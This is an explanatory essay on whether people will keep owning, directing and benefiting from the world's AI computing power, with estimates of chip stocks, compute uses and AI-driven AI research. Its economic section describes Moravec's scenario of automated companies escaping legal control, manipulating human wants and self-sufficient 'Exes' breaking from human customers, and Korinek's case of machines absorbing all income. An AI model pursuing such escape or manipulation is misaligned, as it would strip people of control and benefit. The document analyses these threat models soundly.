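# Will most computing power stay under human economic control?

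## What is being asked, and how machine computing power compares with human brains

Computing power, or compute, is the rate at which a machine can do arithmetic. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Most of the compute used for artificial intelligence (AI) comes from AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Developers use the chips for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the model to do work. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human input, do a growing share of that work. Companies are adding chips so quickly that machines may, within a decade or two, do more computing than all human brains together. It is an open question whether people will still own most of that computing power, decide how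 it is used and have it serve their wants.

On one view, markets keep most machines working for people. A firm buys computing power because it expects customers. Those customers may be other firms with customers of their own, but the chain ends with a person buying something like dinner or a medical scan. Machines may do nearly all the work in between, but human demand pays for it and the profit goes to human shareholders.

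In the other picture, which the roboticist Hans Moravec and the blogger Scott Alexander have each sketched, machines come to work mainly for other machines. Firms run mostly by software buy chips, power and robots from similar firms, and spend what they earn on more of the same. People still own shares and buy things, but their purchases become a smaller part of the total, and some AI systems may come to hold money of their own. This can happen without anyone seizing anything, as long as the part of the economy that serves machines outgrows the part that serves people for long enough.

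Some of the disagreement between these pictures comes from the word "control", which covers three separate things: ownership, direction and end use. Suppose a grocery chain rents a server from a cloud company to plan its delivery routes. The cloud company owns the server and collects the rent. The chain's logistics staff direct the server by deciding what it works on. The end use is delivering groceries to households, whose wants the output ultimately serves.

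The example can be changed one feature at a time. The chain could hand the planning to an AI agent that chooses the software, decides how much server time to rent and reschedules the vans, with nobody checking. People would still own the server and get the groceries, but they would have lost most of their say in how it is used. Or the staff could stay in charge while the vans carry parts to a chip factory that supplies other chip factories. Humans would then own and direct everything, but the server would be only distantly and weakly connected to anything people consume. Or an AI system could own the server, rent it out and keep the proceeds, while the groceries still arrive.

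It is already common for one company to own computing hardware and another to direct its use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). So the answer to "do people control most compute?" can depend on what "control" means. Most of the counts below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI chips.

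### How much computing a brain does

Measuring the shift requires an estimate of the brain's computing power. A widely used one comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and summarised the results in its 2020 *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Carlsmith judged that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could probably match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software, and put the chance that this would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

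This is a claim about what would suffice, so it is weaker than it may sound. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a bridge, has a pile of bricks, and knows of one existing bridge. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but not the smallest number that would do. If the old bridge is steel, its "equivalent" in bricks is unclear until one specifies what the new bridge has to carry.

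Carlsmith put most weight on a method that starts from the brain's cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, which send electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another across 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. A simple model of how one spike affects the receiving neuron takes about one operation, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing whether each neuron fires adds 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which comes to the same range over 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith's best guess was that learning also fits within this range. Slower chemical signals add little.

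A second method estimates the computing power needed to imitate part of the brain, most often the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The answer depends heavily on how the retina is modelled. Moravec's old estimate, which covers only the retina's detection of edges and motion, scales to between 10^12 and 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output scale to between 10^16 and 10^20. Carlsmith read the higher numbers as weak evidence that the cell-by-cell range is too low, but suspected that the networks use far more arithmetic than the job requires. A third method uses the brain's energy consumption, which sets a physical limit on its computing, and a fourth uses the communication between its cells.

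The range could be too low or too high. The exact timing of spikes may matter more than the simple models allow, and if the brain needs the detail found in one very detailed network model of a single neuron, the total would rise to about 10^21. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, so an engineered system might need less than 10^13. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more persuasive, but called the science "very far from settled".

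### How many AI chips there are

Chips differ a lot in power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates these by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One H100 does roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. By coincidence, this is also Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, so one H100-equivalent stands for one brain. A typical AI data centre holds around 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, so by this measure it has the raw computing power of about 100,000 human brains.

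Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That total had tripled within the year. Installation takes months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running by then.

Newer data show a larger stock and slightly slower growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported, on its page *AI chips*, that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Its count for mid-2025 was about 12 million H100-equivalents, so the stock in mid-2026 was roughly 31 million, or one for every 260 people. Epoch AI also found that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only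 reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

That doubling applies to computing power, not to the number of chips. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper report by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, started from about 20 million chips in the summer of 2026 and doubled the number every nine months to reach 200 million by the end of 2028. Part of each doubling in computing power comes from better chips, so the number of chips should grow more slowly.

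### When machines pass brains

Eight billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each total 8×10^24 FLOP/s, 400 times the 2×10^22 FLOP/s of twenty million H100-equivalents. If the stock of H100-equivalents triples every year, it will match the brains in about five and a half years (log 400 / log 3), in mid-2031.

The newer figures give a gap of about 260 and a growth rate of 2.6, and the crossing slips to the spring of 2032. The brain estimate matters far more than either of these:

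| FLOP/s per brain | All human brains | 20 million chips at end of 2025, tripling yearly | 31 million chips in mid-2026, growing 2.6-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8×10^22 | spring 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 10^15 | 8×10^24 | mid-2031 | spring 2032 |
| 10^17 | 8×10^26 | 2035 | early 2037 |

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand, but because machine computing power is growing exponentially, this shifts the date when machines overtake human brains by only about ten years. Errors in the chip count matter much less. Epoch AI's estimates are mostly accurate to within a factor of 1.5 either way, which moves the date by about five months. Counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones would roughly double the machines' total and bring the date forward by about nine months. If each brain is equivalent to 10^21 FLOP/s, a figure Carlsmith thought unlikely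 to be too low, machines would not overtake brains until the late 2040s at the same growth rate.

The weak point in all of these dates is the growth rate, because sustaining it requires rapidly rising spending. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending has to double every year for the stock to grow 2.6-fold a year. After six doublings, annual spending would be $64 trillion, around half of current world output. That could happen only if AI itself made the economy grow much faster, and Epoch AI attaches a similar condition to the fourfold yearly growth of the leading developers.

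If spending instead stays flat at its level in the year to mid-2026, when the stock grew by about 19 million H100-equivalents, and only the chips improve, the total reaches eight billion around 2044. Accounting for old chips wearing out makes the date later. For the central brain estimate, a range from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s seems fairer than any single year.

### What the comparison leaves out

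The largest omission from this comparison is software. Hardware that could match a brain does nothing brain-like without the right program, as Carlsmith stressed. But programs are also becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Chip performance per dollar improves by only about 30% a year, so cheaper hardware explains little of that fall. An operation in 2032 will probably accomplish much more than one today, and machines may surpass brains in useful work well before they do in raw arithmetic.

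FLOP/s also ignores memory and the movement of data, which often limit a computer's speed more than arithmetic does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast signals move through a network. It multiplies the brain's number of synapses by their firing rate to get 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. This is close to the first half of Carlsmith's calculation, but it leaves out the contentious step of guessing how much arithmetic each signal is worth.

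Estimates of growth in chip capacity can differ widely depending on what they measure. Epoch AI's newer index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, shows capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold over a year in which plain arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) says that when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half the predicted throughput. It adds that Epoch AI expects slower growth from now on, because the next generation of chips should bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip, compared with eight times from the older H200 to the GB300.

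Chips also sit idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes a demand-side estimate that assumes only 10 to 30% of the country's AI chips are operating at any given moment. That figure is based on conversations and, by the article's own account, a good deal of guesswork. If 20% held for the whole world, machines would pass human brains in computing actually done nearly two years after passing them in capacity.

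Epoch AI's database covers dedicated AI chips from the largest designers and leaves out phones, laptops, game consoles and ordinary servers. How much these would add is unclear. If we assume that five billion phones each managed 10^12 operations per second, they would add about a sixth to the mid-2026 total. Their share would shrink every year, since phone sales do not grow 2.6-fold annually.

### The crossing point and control

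If the total computing power of machines matched that of human brains, that would not by itself change who owns or controls anything. Engines have long produced more mechanical power than all human muscles together, and people still own them, steer them and benefit from them. Machines could have more computing power than human brains while pension funds owned every chip and every calculation served a household. They could also have much less and still be outside human economic control.

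The ratio affects the three senses of control unequally. Direction takes human time. At the crossing, there is one brain's worth of machine computing for each person alive. At a hundred times that level, nobody could follow more than a small fraction of what the machines were doing, even by spending every waking hour on it. Ownership has no such limit, since one person can own a million chips as easily as one. End use depends on how much people want and can pay for, and on how many of the chips are used to meet those wants instead of to build more chips.

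## What AI computing power is used for today

Chip owners rarely disclose what their chips are used for, so analysts estimate it from electricity figures, cloud bills and the accounts of the few AI developers that have gone public. These estimates cover about half of the world's AI compute reasonably well. For the other half, analysts list likely uses but not how much compute each one takes.

### Who runs the chips

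In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. In September Epoch AI published a modelled estimate for each of them:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
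|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, minus cloud rentals and other uses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, minus other uses |
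| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its known data centres |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 to 51% of the 12 to 16 million probably running at the time. "Less than half" still looks right, though the share is close to half if chips take a long time to install.

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company disclosed that its computers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Newer Nvidia chips do about 75% more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, which raises the estimate to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.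 As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going rental price of chips, and got 1.64 million.

Anthropic's figure is less certain because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That is roughly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. This could be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. The figures for Google and Meta depend on how each company divides its chips internally. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. By outside estimates, recommendation systems used about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025.

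Those systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, account for a large part of what remains, as do cloud customers. Epoch AI says some may also go to smaller language-model developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and software for images, video, biology and robotics, but it has not tried to measure these uses separately.

The leading developers' share is probably growing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. In an illustration from Epoch AI's May article, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.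 The two companies would then account for most use of AI chips.

### Serving customers and building better models

A developer can use its chips to answer customers (inference) or to improve its models (research and development). In 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power to improve its models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute. Its total cloud bill was $6.8 billion, which leaves just under $2 billion for inference.

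Only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research compute spending paid for the final training runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

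By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its $16.3 billion of compute spending about evenly between research and inference, which is running models for customers. That would mean its inference spending more than quadrupled in a year, while its research spending rose by about 60%. Anthropic spent a larger share on research, about 60%. Epoch AI takes Anthropic's research figure of $4.1 billion from press reports and estimates that inference cost $2.7 billion, or 60% of the company's $4.5 billion in revenue, if its gross margin was 40%. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half. These figures are consistent with inference taking a larger share as a developer gains paying customers, but they cover only four companies.

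Most of the available figures for 2026 are totals, but Anthropic's allow a rough estimate of how much of its compute goes to inference. Its annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May, and its compute spending was on course for $6 billion in the second quarter, or $24 billion a year. At the previous year's margin, serving its customers would have cost $27 billion, more than the entire compute bill, so the margin must have risen. Inference would take three quarters of the compute at a 60% margin and a little over a third at 80%. Anthropic has probably moved towards inference as well, but the range is too wide to tell how far.

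If the other three developers split their compute as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, the five together used between 20% and 30% of the world's AI compute to make better AI.

### Work done by agents

Inference is increasingly used to run AI agents. The clearest sign in the hardware is that capacity for running agents has been growing much faster than arithmetic capacity. Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li's index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the test request has 262,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) already in memory, and the model processes about 1,000 new ones. This kind of work suits Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of the world's agent capacity in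 mid-2026 but only half of its arithmetic capacity.

The 4.6 has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, which covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold but not about how buyers used them. For example, a buyer could use a data centre full of Blackwell chips to rank videos.

The same limit applies to forecasts of how many agents the hardware could support. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, is in short supply, so Epoch AI used projected shipments of it to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027. It combined that number with tests of how many requests each chip can handle, and estimated that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, note that this many agents could easily work more hours than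 all American knowledge workers. They also ask whether there would be enough work for the agents, and warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' use.

Evidence about actual use is narrower. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software to many different AI models, sorts its customers' accounts into human, agent and mixed. By August 2026, agent accounts were using 7.3 trillion tokens and human accounts 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Agent use overtook human use in February and had since grown 14-fold, while human use had grown 2.8-fold.

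But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were text the model had already processed and kept in memory, which costs far less than fresh text. Without that text, the agents' total falls to about 1.1 trillion tokens, less than the human accounts' 1.4 trillion, although the human total probably includes some stored text too. OpenRouter is also only one platform, used by people who build software, and some of its traffic falls in the mixed category.

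Human requests still account for a great many tokens worldwide. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. Google handles 1.2 billion of these, and the paper suggests that summaries in Google Search make up a large part of Google's share. The heaviest individual users are software engineers. Some at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, but called the estimates highly uncertain.

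### AI used to develop AI

Among current uses, AI research done with AI comes closest to machines working for machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed public account. Before June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, equivalent to one agent per researcher running around the clock. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, and the top tenth more than $7,000. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this use had recently been doubling about every month.

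Running AI agents for research is still a small part of the compute bill. If a thousand researchers each used $7,000 of compute a day, every day of the year, the total would be about $2.6 billion, or 5% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an older scenario of rapid AI progress, similarly estimated that a leading company would need about 6% of its compute to run a million very fast AI researchers. Most research compute goes to the experiments that the agents help to write and monitor. But the agents' share would soon rise above 5% if their use doubled every month.

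OpenAI's staff still choose the experiments, set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up about 85% of the drop by giving more chips to other models.

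It is harder to establish how much the agents speed up research. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Human researchers remained in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

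Other measures of the same effect give larger numbers. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A July note by METR (2026) started from the company's roughly eightfold increase in code. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula puts the overall gain at 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The benchmark trend is the best guide of the three, since more code and more productive staff matter only if the models improve.

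Outsiders cannot fully check the claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The claim also relies on models Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with little other change in pace.

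### Whose wants the chips serve

These uses differ in how far they are from a person who wants the result for its own sake. One way to measure this distance is to count hand-overs, the times the output passes to someone or goes into another product on the way to that person.

| Use | Who pays | Whose want it finally serves | Hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers to private users | The user, or the developer's investors | The user's | 1 |
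| Search summaries and recommended posts | Advertisers | The reader's and the advertiser's | 1 |
| Agents working for a firm | The firm | Its customers', or their customers' | 2 or more |
| Training and experiments | The developer and its investors | Users of later models | 1 more than the model's eventual use |
| Agents doing AI research | The developer and its investors | Users of later models | 2 more than the model's eventual use |

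When a person asks a chatbot how to cook rice, the computing is one hand-over away from the person it serves. When a grocery chain's agent plans delivery routes, the computing is two hand-overs away, because the plan goes to the chain and the groceries go to households. When an agent writes software for a company that sells it to the grocery chain, the computing is three hand-overs away, and training the model behind that agent adds a fourth.

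Long supply chains are common in any economy. A steel mill serves car buyers even though many steps separate them. AI research is unusual in how much of it depends on expected future demand. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 and took in $4.5 billion, so investors covered more than half of the cost, expecting people or firms to pay for later models. If that demand appears, the research will have served human customers a few years in advance. Otherwise, a large amount of compute will have gone into building models that nobody wanted.

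Cloud rentals are the biggest gap in the table. A customer renting chips from Google may be a hospital, a film studio or another AI developer, and each would belong in a different row.

### What agent traffic can and cannot reveal

A shop owner might ask an agent why deliveries keep arriving late. The agent starts four subagents to check drivers' logs, traffic records, supplier emails and warehouse schedules, and each subagent calls a few more programs. Machines send dozens of requests and the shop owner sends only one, but all of them serve the shop owner's purpose. Similarly, a builder who hires more subcontractors produces more invoices between firms, but the house is still for the family that moves in.

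The available counts rise when a job is split among subagents. OpenAI's figures for how many agents its researchers run at once, for example, include subagents. OpenRouter classifies accounts by signals such as how often they call other software and how long they pause between messages. These signals indicate whether a person is typing, but have little to do with who wanted the answer. Conversely, an engineer's day-long chat with a model about the layout of a chip factory counts as human use, even if the factory's chips will mostly go into making more chips.

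Evidence that machines were serving machines would have to come from tracing payments or instructions. One useful measure would be the share of AI companies' revenue that comes from other AI and chip companies. That revenue could then be traced to see how much of it depends on household purchases. It would be strong evidence if the share stayed high for years while household spending on anything made with AI stagnated. The split of computing power between research and customers is a weaker test. At OpenAI, customers' share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025, the opposite of what we would expect if its machines were increasingly serving other machines.

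The number of tasks that start without a person's request, and how often people step in, would help show how much people direct AI computing. OpenAI has published part of this data for its own researchers, who still often intervene on long tasks. Measuring human ownership would require the fraction of compute bills paid with money that no person or human-owned firm has a claim to. Epoch AI's estimates trace compute only as far as the developer that uses the chips, and OpenRouter's only as far as the account that sends the request, so neither provides this fraction.

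## Why production might always trace back to human wants

No published figures trace spending on AI chips to the people who ultimately pay for them. The view that every chain of buyers ends with a person is therefore based on reasoning about how an economy works.

Martin Ford, who wrote about automation in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, makes this argument using gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output. When General Motors buys steel, statisticians don't add the purchase to GDP, but count the steel when somebody buys the car. Economists call the steel purchase intermediate demand and the car purchase final demand. Ford thinks machines can create only intermediate demand, however many there are, and a person still has to buy the end product.

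### Companies with human customers

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) applied this reasoning to companies with no human workers or managers, which he expected by about 2050. They would still be corporations in law. Corporations can already own property and sign contracts, but they have no legal right to exist, and they go under if they cannot pay their expenses. Moravec predicted that the biggest expense would be tax and that most income would come from "choosy human customers". Food and ordinary manufactured goods would be too cheap to yield much profit, so to pay their taxes companies would have to keep inventing new products, such as robot playmates or holidays anywhere in the solar system. A company whose products bored people would lose its income and close.

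Customers without money would have little influence, so the scheme also relies on votes. Moravec saw no reason to let robots vote. Human voters would set the taxes, live on the proceeds and have company law written into the machines' software. Some clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against any that escaped legal control. But a community that taxed its companies too heavily would drive them away.

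Moravec also described how this hold could weaken. Companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology and use them to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". The purchases would still trace back to human wants, but the companies would have helped shape those wants.

Distance from Earth would weaken human control much more. High taxes on large or dangerous plants would push companies to do their research on asteroids, where energy and room are cheap. A research division there would still depend on Earth's customers as long as it sent product designs home to a parent company. If the parent failed, the division would have no customers, owe no taxes and rarely face the situations its built-in laws cover. Moravec called such divisions "Exes", a name he also gave to people who had turned themselves into machines and left Earth. Exes would redesign themselves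 as they liked, trade inventions with one another and absorb neighbours that fell behind. Their economy would grow faster than Earth's.

Self-sufficiency matters more here than being in space. The orphaned division escapes because it can get energy, materials and repairs without selling anything to people. A plant on Earth that could do the same would not need human customers either, though governments could still tax it or shut it down.

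### Firms that sell to firms that sell to people

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion by following a company as it changes over time. The company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time with software and robots, and each replacement makes commercial sense. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but no person benefits from it.

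Alexander doubted that matters would go that far. The first firms had to sell to people, because there were no other firms to sell to. Later firms could sell to other firms, but every order would still trace back to something a person wanted. He thought ownership worked the same way. People put up the money for the first firms, so however many funds own shares in other funds, people remain the "stockholders of last resort". He was less sure of this step and asked whether it was right.

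Alexander allowed for a few exceptions. Each layer of firms might depart slightly from what the layer below wanted, and these departures could add up to a large one over a hundred layers. A rich donor might set up an organisation with a purpose of its own, such as supporting mathematical research. Or a group of firms might fall into a loop, buying only from and selling only to one another. Alexander thought a loop could form only by accident, because nobody wants one and so nobody would pay to create it. His example was two pricing programs that drove up the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. The programs reacted to each other in a way nobody had planned, but they changed only a price, whereas a loop that absorbed much of the world's computing power would have to produce things.

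David McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, gives the trace-back argument a mathematical form. The model is an economy with no human labour, in which many processes turn some goods into others. Running process k at rate z_k uses up good i at the rate z_k·In_k,i and makes it at the rate z_k·Out_k,i. What remains of good i for people is

x_i = Endow_i + Σ_k z_k (Out_k,i − In_k,i),

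where Endow_i is the supply from nature. The economy's aim is to make Σ_i p_i x_i as large as possible, where p_i is the price at which people buy exactly the amount on offer.

Some goods, such as engines that go only into cars, are never sold in shops and have no retail price. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich showed how to price them anyway. A production plan is optimal, in the sense that no small change improves it, exactly when each of these goods can be given a "shadow price" at which every running process breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. If a car sells for $20,000 and everything in it apart from the engine costs $16,000, the engine's shadow price is $4,000. Firms run by software could seek profit at these prices without a central planner, and their best plan would be the one that serves car buyers.

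That conclusion holds because McAllester defines the economy's aim as human consumption. If the prices in the formula came from another kind of buyer, the same proof would show the economy serving that buyer. The theorem also applies only to an economy that has already found its best plan. McAllester warns that the method used to steer a changing economy must stay aimed at what people buy. McAllester also notes that weighting by price counts a rich person's wants more heavily than a poor person's.

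### A loop of steel and robots

Alexander illustrated his loop with two companies, one that uses steel to make mining robots and another that uses mining robots to make steel. He did not know whether a whole economy could run this way, but simple arithmetic is enough to tell whether two companies could.

Suppose producing a unit of steel wears out 0.5 robots, and building a robot takes 0.8 units of steel. Making the steel for one new robot then wears out 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 robots. The companies wear out less than one robot for each one they build, so the loop yields a surplus.

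If the companies start with 100 robots and about 126 units of steel, then in one round the robots produce 200 units of steel and the starting steel becomes about 158 robots. In the next round, these become about 316 units of steel and 250 robots. Both stocks grow by a factor of 1/√0.4, or about 1.58, every round, without the companies selling anything to anyone else. The square root appears because robots take two rounds to become steel and then robots again.

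| Robots used up per unit of steel | Steel per robot | Product | Change in stocks each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 1.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | × 1.12 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 | none |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 1.125 | × 0.94 |

Worsening conditions could move a loop down this table. If the best ore ran out and making each unit of steel wore out 1.25 robots, growth would stop. If each robot also took 0.9 units of steel to make, the stocks would shrink by about 6% a round.

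The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of bookkeeping, known as input–output analysis, and used it to describe real economies. For thousands of goods, a large table of input requirements replaces the two numbers, and the table's largest eigenvalue replaces √0.4. If that eigenvalue is below 1, the economy can make more than it uses up. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if all its output goes back into production. His model has no final customer, because workers' food is one more input, like fuel, and owners reinvest the rest.

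A real loop would need far more than steel and robots. Suppose the two companies have to trade steel for chips and electricity from outside. Growth stops when this takes 1.2 extra units of steel per robot, since (0.8 + 1.2) × 0.5 = 1. The trade gives people some hold on the loop, because the buyers of the steel are people or firms that may serve them. That hold disappears only if the loop makes its own chips and power, which no group of firms comes close to doing today.

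Steven Byrnes, who works on the risks of advanced AI, expects that to change. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he asks readers to imagine an automated factory that builds copies of itself from common materials and sunlight, and points out that cyanobacteria already do this and can double in a day. A commenter suggested that scarce resources would limit such growth. Byrnes answered that a shortage of a component lasts only until somebody designs around it, and that brains prove one can build a thinking machine from sugar, water and oxygen. The commenter agreed that such problems could be solved, but expected the slowest input to set the pace, and named electricity and chips as likely constraints. The brain does show that no rare material is essential, but it gives little indication of how many years the redesign would take.

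If a loop of this kind became possible, somebody would still have to pay for the first robots. Alexander asked why a rich person would want to do that, and the table suggests that it would be profitable. An owner who puts in 100 robots has 158 after one round and 250 after two. The owner could sell some later to buy a yacht, but would be richer after waiting another round. The owner could also take out up to 37% of each round's output without stopping the growth, so the size of such loops would depend on how much owners put back. A productive loop can run without any human customer as long as its owner keeps reinvesting. People could own and direct every robot in it while its output met no human want beyond the owner's wish to be richer.

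No loop can grow forever on a finite planet. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek considers what happens once land and energy set a limit. He treats both people and machines as things that absorb resources, supply work and multiply when they get more than they need for upkeep. An invented example in the style of his model leaves out human labour and gives land half of all income, so output equals the square root of the number of machines. Each machine in the example needs 0.1 units of output for upkeep.

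If people own the land, they add machines only as long as each new one produces more than its upkeep. They stop at 25 machines, which produce 5 units, use 2.5 for upkeep and leave 2.5 for people. If the machines receive the land's income, they multiply until there are 100, when upkeep takes all 10 units produced and people get nothing. Korinek calls an economy at this extreme "well-functioning" and considers it a fallacy that humans must provide the demand. In the example, people get their 2.5 units because they own the land, and their wants as customers play no part.

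### Goods that nobody can afford

An old worry about automation is that an economy that stops paying people will run out of customers. If that is right, companies cannot abandon human buyers without ruining themselves. Moravec described the extreme case, in which robots fill warehouses with essential goods that people have no money to buy.

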